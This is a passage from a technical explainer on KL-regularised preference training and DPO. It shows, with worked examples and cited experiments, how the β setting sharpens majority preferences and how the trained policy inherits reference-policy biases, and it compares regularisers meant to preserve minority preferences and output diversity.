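$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In the running example, A has a reward of 1.39, B has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each half the time. At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are 4 and 1, so the ideal policy gives A 80% of the time. The condition holds because 1.39 − ln 1.6 and 0 − ln 0.4 both equal 0.92.

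The formula gives the policy that training aims for, but real training may not reach it. A network may be unable to represent that policy, and Fan notes that common algorithms only approximate the objective.

### How DPO reaches the same solution

Direct preference optimisation starts from the same formula and solves it for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

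*Z* is a sum over every possible reply, which is too expensive to compute. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this doesn't matter for comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the ln *Z* terms cancel:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

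DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible. With 80 choices for A and 20 for B, the best fit makes the bracket equal to ln 4, or 1.39, which is the reward gap between A and B that a separate reward model would learn.

Each judgement pushes the policy towards the preferred reply, with a weight equal to the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the opposite choice. At the solution, the 80 judgements for A have a weight of 0.2 each and the 20 for B have a weight of 0.8 each, so both sides push with a total of 16. The minority's judgements do affect the result, but the two sides balance at an implied reward gap of 1.39. This gap is β times the change in the policy's log-odds of A over B from the reference policy, so at β = 0.1 the log-odds must move by 13.9.

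### Sharpening and inheritance

For two replies, the ideal policy's odds are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

if the rewards reproduce the population share *p*. With *p* = 0.8, the ideal policy gives A this often:

| How often the reference policy gives A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
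| 50% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% |
| 30% | 63.2% | 87.3% | 99.9998% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 64.0% | 99.999% |
| One time in a million | 0.0004% | 0.0016% | 51% |

Two distortions produce these numbers. Sharpening raises the population's odds to the power 1/β, which accounts for the changes along the top row. Inheritance from the reference policy multiplies the result by the reference odds, which accounts for the changes down each column. Inheritance can make the policy favour the minority's choice. If the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 1 usually gives B, although 80% of people prefer A.

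Adjusting β can make the two distortions cancel for one pair of replies. If the reference policy gives A 30% of the time, β = 0.62 makes the trained policy give A 80% of the time. But a pair on which people split 60/40, with a reference policy that gives each reply equally often, needs β = 1, and training normally applies one β to every pair.

At the settings developers normally use, sharpening is the main effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives typical values of β, the weight on the KL penalty, as 0.01 to 0.1. These values raise the population's odds to a power between 10 and 100, so even a narrow majority can become a large one. With an even reference policy, a 60/40 split becomes a 98.3% majority at β = 0.1, while a 51/49 split becomes a 60% majority at β = 0.1 and a 98% majority at β = 0.01.

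These figures assume that rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers also do not choose β with population shares in mind. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models used a controller that adjusted β to reach a target KL divergence. The controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the policy drifted too far from the reference, and lowered β when the policy stayed too close. The lecture also shows a 7-billion-parameter model trained on automatically checked answers with β = 0. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy gives the highest-reward reply every time, and other replies remain only because training falls short of that ideal.

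### The reference policy as a prior

The formula for the ideal policy has the form of Bayes' rule. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, exp(*r*/β) as the evidence from the reward, and the ideal policy as the posterior. The unknown is which reply the model should write. The prior is the model's distribution over replies before preference training, which the rewards then shift.

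Training approximates this posterior. The objective for any policy π equals

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

so maximising it is the same as minimising the divergence from π\*. In the example at β = 1, the first term is 0.92. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of 0.22 from the 80/20 policy and therefore scores about 0.69. This is variational inference, the method that Simpson and Gurevych used to approximate the posterior over raters' tastes. The KL divergence in this expression is between the policy and its target, whereas the penalty measures the divergence between the policy and the reference.

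Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, which they call distribution collapse. Neither perfect exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this. The Bayesian view also separates choosing which distribution the model should have from choosing how to get close to it. Reinforcement learning combines these two decisions, and a training run can fail at either one.

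Fan extends this reading to other ways of adapting a model, including reward-weighted fine-tuning. In this method, developers sample replies from the reference policy, weight each by exp(*r*/β), and train the model to imitate them. Suppose the sample contains 50 copies of A and 50 of B. If each copy of A has a weight of 4 at β = 1 and each copy of B a weight of 1, the model learns to give A 200 times out of 250, or 80%. At β = 0.1, each copy of A has about a million times the weight of a copy of B. The sharpening comes from the target distribution, so replacing reinforcement learning with imitation does not avoid it.

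Another is in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Fan treats the examples as evidence about the task and the model's answer as an approximate posterior prediction. Adding rewards gives a target of the same form as before, except that the reward for a reply can also depend on the examples. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made nearly identical updates when the model already gave good replies a reasonable probability, but different updates when it did not. The same limit affects minorities, because if the reference policy almost never writes the reply they want, its samples will usually not include that reply, so training cannot reward it.

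### Counting 1/β votes

In the Bayesian reading, a small β resembles the assumption that raters disagree only because some of them make errors. In the error model, where each rater picks the better reply with probability 0.8, ten judgements for A and none for B give odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, that A is better. Training with β = 0.1 produces the same odds of choosing A if the reference policy gives both replies equal probability. In general, the ideal policy's odds are those of a Bayesian who believes there is one right answer and has heard 1/β independent raters all choose A.

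For 100 raters split 80 to 20, the same model gave A odds of 4⁶⁰. A policy gives A the same odds when β = 1/60 (about 0.017), which is within the usual range. At such settings, the policy treats the minority much as a statistician would if they assumed that all disagreement was error.

This posterior is odd, though, because it does not depend on how much data there is. A 4 to 1 split among five raters gives the same estimated reward gap as an 8,000 to 2,000 split among 10,000 raters, and so the same ideal policy. β sets the number of imaginary votes, and developers choose β for other reasons.

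Sharpening also magnifies chance differences in the ratings. If 100 people from an evenly split population rate the pair, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least 55 of them will choose the same reply. A 55/45 count gives a reward gap of 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy gives the winning reply 88% of the time. If two synonyms have exactly equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between them. Slocum and colleagues say instead that it would nearly always pick one of two equally liked synonyms, which is roughly right in practice because the reward model makes small errors.

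### Should the policy be random at all?

In an online discussion of the Bayesian argument, other researchers objected to its premise. They argued that if one reply looks best, the model should give that reply rather than choose at random, and that a developer who wants variety should reward it directly. For example, when a model makes several attempts at a problem, the reward for each new attempt could be lower the more it resembles the failed ones. On this view, the KL penalty is a practical device that keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model stays accurate. Other ways of limiting the size of updates might work as well.

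Korbak replied that methods such as early stopping limit the KL divergence implicitly, so they still amount to updating a prior. A Bayesian also should not trust a reward model blindly, and the knowledge and values in human text may be a useful prior. Korbak thinks better exploration does not solve the problem, because "the optimal policy itself is the problem".

The objection partly holds even when people really want different things. If the model cannot tell who is asking, always giving A matches the preference of 80% of users. A policy that gives A 80% of the time matches only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% on average, but it sometimes gives the minority what they want.

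Variety is more clearly useful when one user can see several replies. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that requires coordinates, where 60% of the preferred solutions in the training data use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. A policy that reproduced those shares would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If the policy is instead trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, and the reference policy uses both methods equally often, the chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts is about 16%.

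To encourage diversity, a reward has to depend on several replies together. If each reply is scored separately, the expected reward of a mixture is the average of its replies' rewards, so it can never exceed the reward of the best one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) tested a reward for diversity on a task where a model had to find a path through a graph and several routes were valid. The reward for each attempt depended partly on whether it used different kinds of node from the other attempts at the same problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty explored relatively few kinds of route, and the extra reward increased the number significantly. However, this was variety between correct solutions, and a model rewarded for variety alone would not learn that 20% of people want B and nobody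 wants some third reply C.

### Collapse with a perfect reward model

Earlier researchers often blamed biased policies on the reward model, arguing either that one reward cannot represent several groups or that the model overfits limited data. Xiao and colleagues show that the bias remains even if the reward model represents the population perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores the minority's preference.

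Their main concern is that the ideal policy inherits the reference policy's biases. Even at β = 1, it reproduces the share of the population that prefers each reply only if the reference policy gives the replies equal probability, and no language model gives equal probability to all possible texts. If the reference policy gives one of two replies practically all the probability, so does the ideal policy. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family does not remove the reference policy's influence.

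To check how uneven reference policies are, Xiao and colleagues generated two replies to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities each model gave its replies. One reply's share of the pair's total probability was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward models' predicted preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that differences in length make the probabilities so uneven. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, or word fragment, so longer texts are far less probable. If each extra token has a probability of one half, a reply that is 20 tokens longer is 2²⁰ (about a million) times less probable, which is enough to cancel an 80/20 preference at β = 0.1.

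This comparison probably overstates how much inheritance affects people's values. Someone who wants a blunt reply will accept many wordings. If all blunt replies have one reward and all gentle replies another, the formula applies to the total probability of each kind. Each long reply is improbable, but there are many more possible long replies than short ones, so the totals may be much closer than the probabilities of two individual replies.

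Xiao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with the standard penalty and measured the KL divergence between the policy's shares on such pairs and the reward model's. It rose from 1.53 at β = 0.1 to 2.23 at β = 1. The divergence would rise in this way if inheritance were the main problem, because a stronger penalty holds the policy closer to the reference. But their target is the reward divided by β, so it also changes with β, and the figures do not count sharpening as an error.

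Slocum and colleagues are more concerned with sharpening. In one of their examples, survey respondents choose the best way to reduce income inequality from four options, which get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the rewards reproduce these shares and the reference policy gives each option equal probability, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the leading option 99.996% of the time. The leading option doesn't need a large majority, because training raises its odds against each other option to the tenth power.

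Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. For sharpening, the formula supports this second account, because a stronger penalty brings the policy closer to the population's shares, up to β = 1, and removing the penalty makes the collapse complete. Inheritance, however, does come from the penalty. Slocum and colleagues' underlying objection is that one coefficient controls both effects, so a developer who raises β to reduce sharpening also ties the policy more closely to the reference. They and Xiao and colleagues each propose a different regulariser to avoid this.

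### "Designed to mode collapse"

The same formula explains why models trained by reinforcement learning lose variety on tasks that have nothing to do with public opinion. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the objective has a diverse solution at all, assuming unlimited computation and perfect optimisation. By a diverse solution they mean one where every high-reward reply has a high probability. They find that under common settings it often has none, for three reasons:

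- **Unequal rewards.** If the reference policy gives two replies equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one *e*¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times more probable.
- **Equal rewards.** If two replies have the same reward, the ideal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between them, whatever β is. Weakening the penalty never helps the rarer one.
- **Unequal rewards and unequal reference probabilities.** Two replies come out equally probable only at one value of β, which is the reward difference divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference policy.

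They tested the third point on a simulated policy with two good regions. One had a reward of 1.0, and the other had a reward of 0.75 but a higher probability under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the policy's preference will switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

GX-Chen and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty in either direction can produce a diverse or a concentrated policy, depending on β, the rewards and the reference policy. Many researchers instead expect the usual direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), to favour one kind of reply and the reverse, KL(π_ref ‖ π), to cover them all. In the 80/20 example, however, the direction makes a large difference. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, their formula for the reversed penalty gives B 3.5% of the time, compared with one in a million under the usual penalty. At β = 0.01, B still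 gets about 0.4%. As β falls, the minority's share shrinks roughly in proportion to β under the reversed penalty, but exponentially in 1/β under the usual one.

Their remedy changes the rewards. A developer sets a threshold for a good reply, and the method picks the good reply that the reference policy finds most probable, called the anchor, *z*. Every good reply *y* then gets the reward

$$r(z) + \beta\big(\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

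The extra term exactly cancels the differences in the reference policy's probabilities for good replies, so the ideal policy gives them all the same probability. In the 80/20 example, it would give A and B 50% each if both passed the threshold. This prevents collapse, but it discards the population shares and doesn't boost replies below the threshold.

In the simplest test on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random number, either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. Under ordinary training, with a range of penalty strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers, in most cases 1, which the original model favoured. With the modified rewards, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

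The ideal policy cannot fully explain this result, because it would have kept the original model's ratio between 1 and 2. Unless that ratio was already extreme, a run that drops one of them has gone further than the objective requires. In the terms of Korbak and colleagues, this looks like both a badly chosen target and a failure to approximate it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found less collapse in a toy problem with 100 actions and two equally rewarded regions, where a standard algorithm with any β above zero kept both regions. They attribute the loss of variety in ordinary reinforcement learning to the optimisation process, since its ideal policy preserves the ratio between equally good answers.

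On creative questions, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and scored the results with a different one. They also counted how many of the model's answers to a question were distinct:

| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary, GRPO algorithm | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary, RLOO algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 |
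| Modified rewards, usual KL direction | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| Modified rewards, reversed KL direction | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard error of each count is about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss of distinct answers here, and only the last row shows a convincing gain. A measure of how much the answers differ in meaning fell under every kind of training, including both versions of the new method. In a third test, on designing drug molecules, training with the modified rewards produced 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, with little change in how varied their structures were.

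### Does the penalty prevent collapse?

Other papers credit the KL penalty with preventing collapse. Rafailov and colleagues write that it maintains diversity and stops the model from settling on single high-reward answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the policy cannot become deterministic. If the reference policy gives every action some probability, then so does the optimal policy, because exp(*r*/β) is never zero.

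The proof is correct, but it guarantees very little to a minority. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy in the 80/20 example gives B about once in a million replies. Over 100 million requests, it would give B about 95 times, compared with 20 million times under proportional representation, so almost all of the 20% who prefer B would never see it.

The KL penalty preserves some diversity. If the reference policy has several ways of wording a gentle reply and they all earn the same reward, the ideal policy keeps them in the same proportions. This variety among equally rewarded replies comes from the reference policy, and it can be large even when one side of a disagreement has almost disappeared. The penalty can also keep a model fluent, which was one of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for valuing it.

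### When sharpening removes mistakes

If the 20 raters who chose B were wrong, sharpening helps. A policy that copied the 80/20 split would give the worse reply to one user in five, while the sharpened policy at β = 0.1 gives it to about one in a million. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

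Slocum and colleagues partly accept this defence. In their experiments, models did best somewhere between standard training and proportional representation. They suggest that noise in the preference data may be one reason, because sharpening then acts like a majority vote. They trained on data from Bai and colleagues and cite its 37% disagreement rate as evidence of noise. But that rate measures disagreement between raters and researchers, and does not show how much of it was error.

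Sharpening can help only if the majority is right. In Rafailov and colleagues' example, raters would split 50/50 over the misconception, so the reward gap would be zero and the policy would keep the reference policy's ratio. If 55% of raters believed the misconception, the model would repeat it 88% of the time, given an even reference policy and β = 0.1. Sharpening also amplifies errors that raters share, such as a bias towards longer replies, just as it amplifies correct judgements.

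The defence is strong where the majority is usually right, which may cover much of what people ask language models. It does not apply when a user is grieving and some people would want the reply to be religious and others secular. Xiao and colleagues likewise want the policy to match the share of people who prefer each reply only on prompts that have no single correct answer. Standard training does not separate these prompts from the others, because an 80/20 split among raters gives a reward gap of 1.39 whether they disagreed about a date or about how to comfort someone.

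## Regularisers designed to reproduce the spread of opinion

Under the standard penalty, the ideal policy reproduces the population's shares only if β is 1 and the reference policy gives the replies equal probability. Two groups of researchers have redesigned the penalty to remove these conditions. Xiao and colleagues derive the regulariser from the policy they want it to produce. Slocum and colleagues weight the two parts of the KL penalty separately.

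### Deriving the preference-matching regulariser

Xiao and colleagues call a policy preference matching if it gives each reply the probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

With two replies this is the Bradley–Terry share, so rewards of 1.39 and 0 give 80% and 20%. They then look for a function *R* of a reply's probability that makes this policy the best one when added to the reward. For replies with rewards *r_i* and probabilities π_*i*, the objective is

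$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i \pi_i\,\big(r_i + R(\pi_i)\big)$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the total, so *r_i* + *R*(π_*i*) + π_*i* *R*′(π_*i*) must be the same for every reply. The matching condition adds that *r_i* equals ln π_*i* plus a constant. Together they give

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\ln \pi + \text{constant}$$

and differentiating both sides gives

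$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

The first two terms are the second derivative of π*R*(π). Integrating −1/π twice and dividing by π gives the solution:

$$R(\pi) = -\ln \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

Neither constant affects which policy is best. *C*₁ adds the same amount to every policy's score, and so does the *C*₂/π term, whose average is *C*₂ times the number of possible replies. The remaining term is −ln π, whose average is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its replies.

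In the 80/20 example, a policy that gives A 80% of the time scores 1.61 in total, with 1.11 from reward and 0.50 from entropy. A policy that always gives A scores 1.39, all from reward. An even split also scores 1.39, half from reward and half from entropy.

Entropy bonuses are common in reinforcement learning, but developers usually tune the weight to get good exploration. Here the weight has to be exactly 1, because any other value would sharpen or flatten the shares. The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, and a different model of how people choose would need a different regulariser.

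A preference-matching policy reproduces the probabilities implied by the reward model, which may differ from the spread of opinion in the population. In an earlier example, 60% of raters ranked three replies A, B, C and 40% ranked them B, C, A, and the best-fitting rewards for A, B and C were 0, 0.31 and −1.24. With these rewards, the policy would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although most raters put A first and nobody put C first.

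### Why text needs a reference policy

The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over *k* replies is ln *k* minus the entropy. Preference matching is therefore the standard objective with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible text the same probability. A uniform reference is harmless with two replies but causes trouble with language. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it could write about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. For one good reply to be as probable as all the rest together, its reward would have to be about 104 higher than theirs. The scores for nonsense may also be unreliable, because reward models learn from sensible replies.

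When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain regulariser, the model stopped producing natural sentences. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. The difference was smaller for Llama-2-7B, whose perplexity was 7.15 with the plain regulariser and 5.48 with the standard penalty.

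Conditional preference matching chooses the regulariser for each reply according to the reply's probability under the reference policy. Replies at or above a threshold probability get the entropy bonus, −ln π, and the rest get the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1. The ideal probabilities are then proportional to *e^r* above the threshold and to π_ref *e^r* below it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the reference policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. Both replies qualify, so the ideal policy gives A 80% of the time, compared with 86% under the standard penalty at β = 1. But if the reference policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, B misses the threshold and the ideal policy gives it 2.4% of the time, slightly less than the 2.7% under the standard penalty. The method therefore corrects the reference policy's bias only between replies that policy already gives fairly often.

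A complete reply of 100 tokens rarely has a probability as high as 0.3, so the thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5 in the experiments presumably apply to single tokens. The proof of matching concerns whole replies and may not hold when the thresholds apply to single tokens.

### How closely the trained models matched

Xiao and colleagues trained both models on data from Bai and colleagues. As in their test of the standard penalty, they measured the KL divergence between the policy's split on pairs of replies and the reward model's. These are the results for the threshold with the lowest divergence in each case:

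| Model | β | Training | Divergence | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | Standard | 1.53 | 5.48 | 131 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | Conditional matching | 1.33 | 6.17 | 256 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Standard | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Conditional matching | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 |
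| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Conditional matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 |

The paper's headline improvements are 29% for Llama (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 41% for OPT (from 1.16 to 0.68). The OPT figure comes from β = 0.1, where dividing the reward by β sharpens the target. Only the runs at β = 1 test whether a policy reproduces the reward model's shares, and OPT improved by 24% in those runs.

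Even after the improvement, the policies were far from matching the spread of opinion. On a pair split 80/20 in favour of A, a policy that always gave A would have a divergence of 0.22, and one that always gave B would have a divergence of 1.61. Llama's average divergence was 1.57.

Replies more than doubled in length at β = 1, to what looks like the maximum the researchers allowed. The regulariser may have caused this, since every extra token makes a reply less probable and so adds to −ln π. That would also explain why the reported entropy of the Llama policy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 even though the method rewards entropy. If those figures are per token, as their size suggests, the entropy of a whole reply rose from about 113 to about 200.

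Xiao and colleagues interpret the small rise in perplexity as a modest loss of quality and recommend thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5. But they calculate perplexity from the policy's own probabilities, so it measures how certain the model is, not whether people would prefer its replies. Readers might well dislike replies that are twice as long.

### Splitting the penalty in two

Slocum and colleagues observe that the KL divergence is a difference between two quantities:

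$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy. *H*(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the policy writes replies that the reference policy finds improbable. For the 80/20 policy and an even reference policy, the cross-entropy is 0.693 and the entropy is 0.500, which gives the KL divergence of 0.193 from the first worked example. The standard penalty gives both terms the weight β. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, α:

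$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

The entropy weight α controls sharpening, and the ratio β/α controls how strongly the reference policy influences the trained policy. Setting α = β recovers the standard penalty, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives Xiao and colleagues' unconditional regulariser.

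A developer can train on comparisons directly, as in DPO, by minimising

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\alpha \ln \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

With an 80/20 split, the best fit makes the bracket equal to 1.39 when A is the preferred reply. If α = 1 and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy's log-odds of A over B are also 1.39, so it gives A 80% of the time whatever the value of β.

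The paper says that α = 1 recovers proportional representation, but according to a corollary the result is "weighted by a reference policy prior". At α = 1 and β = 0.1, a reference policy that produces A 10% of the time lowers the trained policy's share for A from 80% to 76%. If the reference policy makes A a million times less probable than B, which a difference of 20 tokens in length could do, A's share falls to 50%. Setting β to zero would remove this influence, but then nothing would keep the policy writing natural language.

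### Experiments with Mistral-7B

Increasing α has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising the standard policy's probability for each whole reply to the power β/α and rescaling. Slocum and colleagues call α/β the global temperature. A language model's ordinary temperature setting does something similar for each token separately, so any token can introduce an error. If a high temperature produces a stray token 1% of the time, only 13% of 200-token replies will have no stray tokens.

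In the first experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on data from Bai and colleagues with β = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They generated 16 replies to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations, and in six of the nine when DPO used sampling rules that cut off improbable tokens. Quality still fell as diversity rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense. Several of the measures relied on GPT-4o-mini, so the results partly reflect that model's judgements.

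In a related test, the researchers sampled 32 responses to each of 60 political statements. At a global temperature of 2, the responses varied in stance about as much as DPO's did at an ordinary temperature of 1.4, and they were more coherent. But a wider range of stances may not match the range held by any population, and the researchers did not compare the two.

In the second experiment, a different Mistral-7B model made 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. The figures are the percentage of problems it solved at least once. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH is harder.

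| Problems | DPO | DPO, ordinary temperature 1.1 | Soft, global temperature 1.1 | Soft, global temperature 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, hard | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, hard | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K, medium | 85.3 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| MATH, medium | 69.1 | 62.7 | 62.0 | 67.0 |

The best setting of soft preference learning beat DPO by 10 percentage points on hard GSM8K problems and by 4 on hard MATH problems. The best setting differed between the two, and a temperature of 1.2 did worse than DPO on hard GSM8K problems. DPO was best on medium problems, where many attempts succeed anyway and spreading them out wastes some. With min-p sampling, which cuts off improbable tokens, added to each method, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning did best on hard MATH problems.

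We can infer little about proportional representation from these gains. With β = 0.1, global temperatures of 1.1 and 1.2 correspond to α = 0.11 and 0.12. On an 80/20 pair with an even reference policy, B would appear about once in 300,000 replies at the first temperature and once in 100,000 at the second. At a global temperature of 2, it would appear about once in 1,000. Full proportionality needs a temperature of 10, near the top of the range in the first experiment.

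The third experiment measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answers an 80% probability. DPO made calibration worse than before preference training. With soft preference learning, calibration improved as the global temperature rose, eventually surpassing the original model's, while accuracy stayed close to DPO's. At temperatures slightly above 1, both accuracy and calibration were better than with DPO. The experiment shows that less sharpening reduces overconfidence, but because the questions have right answers, it does not test whether the probabilities match people's opinions.

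Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the judgements may explain why the best α lay between the standard setting and 1. But a large entropy bonus may encourage bad text, as it did for OPT-1.3B. Quality would then peak below α = 1 even if every judgement for the minority reply were sincere. A developer could separate the two explanations by training on data where repeated judgements had already shown which disagreements were stable.

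### Changing the divergence

A simpler idea is to keep the standard objective but replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance from the reference policy. The usual penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the opposite direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is the forward KL. Both are *f*-divergences, which average a convex function *f* of the ratio π/π_ref over the reference policy.

The reference policy's influence remains under every member of this family because, as Xiao and colleagues show, the ideal policy always has the form

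$$\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; g\!\left(\frac{r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where *g* is the inverse of the derivative of *f*, and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two replies with equal rewards keep the reference policy's ratio, whichever divergence the developer chooses. Reverse KL is also the only member of the family that reproduces Bradley–Terry shares when the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. For forward KL, *g* makes the probability proportional to π_ref/(λ − *r*). With an even reference policy, it matches an 80/20 split at β = 0.74 and a 60/40 split at β = 0.97, so no single β works for both.

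The table shows how often each ideal policy gives A when 80% of people prefer it:

| Method | Reference policy gives A 50% | Reference policy gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 99.9999% | 99.999% |
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 80% | 31% |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 96.5% | 93.6% |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 76% | 44% |
| Soft preference learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 80% | 76% |
| Preference matching, unconditional | 80% | 80% |

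Forward KL delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed KL penalty cannot stop a policy from concentrating on its best option once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. The same holds for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. With two replies and an even reference policy, the worse reply's share falls below 1% when the gap exceeds 4.6 times β under reverse KL and about 49 times β under forward KL. For a pair on which preferences split 80/20, this happens once β drops below 0.30 under reverse KL and 0.028 under forward KL.

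Experiments on problems with checkable answers have given mixed results on whether replacing reverse KL with another divergence helps. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, observe that reinforcement learning often improves a model's first attempt but makes it less likely to succeed within several attempts. They use divergences that penalise dropping anything the original model could do, and report gains on both measures. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL beat forward KL at mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, note that these labels can be misleading, since the usual way of estimating the penalty in GRPO, a popular training algorithm, produces the updates of forward KL.

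In both experiments, forward KL preserves only the variety already in the original model's replies, so it does not help a minority if that model rarely produced the reply they prefer.

### Matching a distribution directly

Other methods define a target distribution and train the policy towards it. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) treats alignment as learning a distribution from pairwise preferences rather than maximising reward. The other methods here keep rewards or preference pairs but use them differently.

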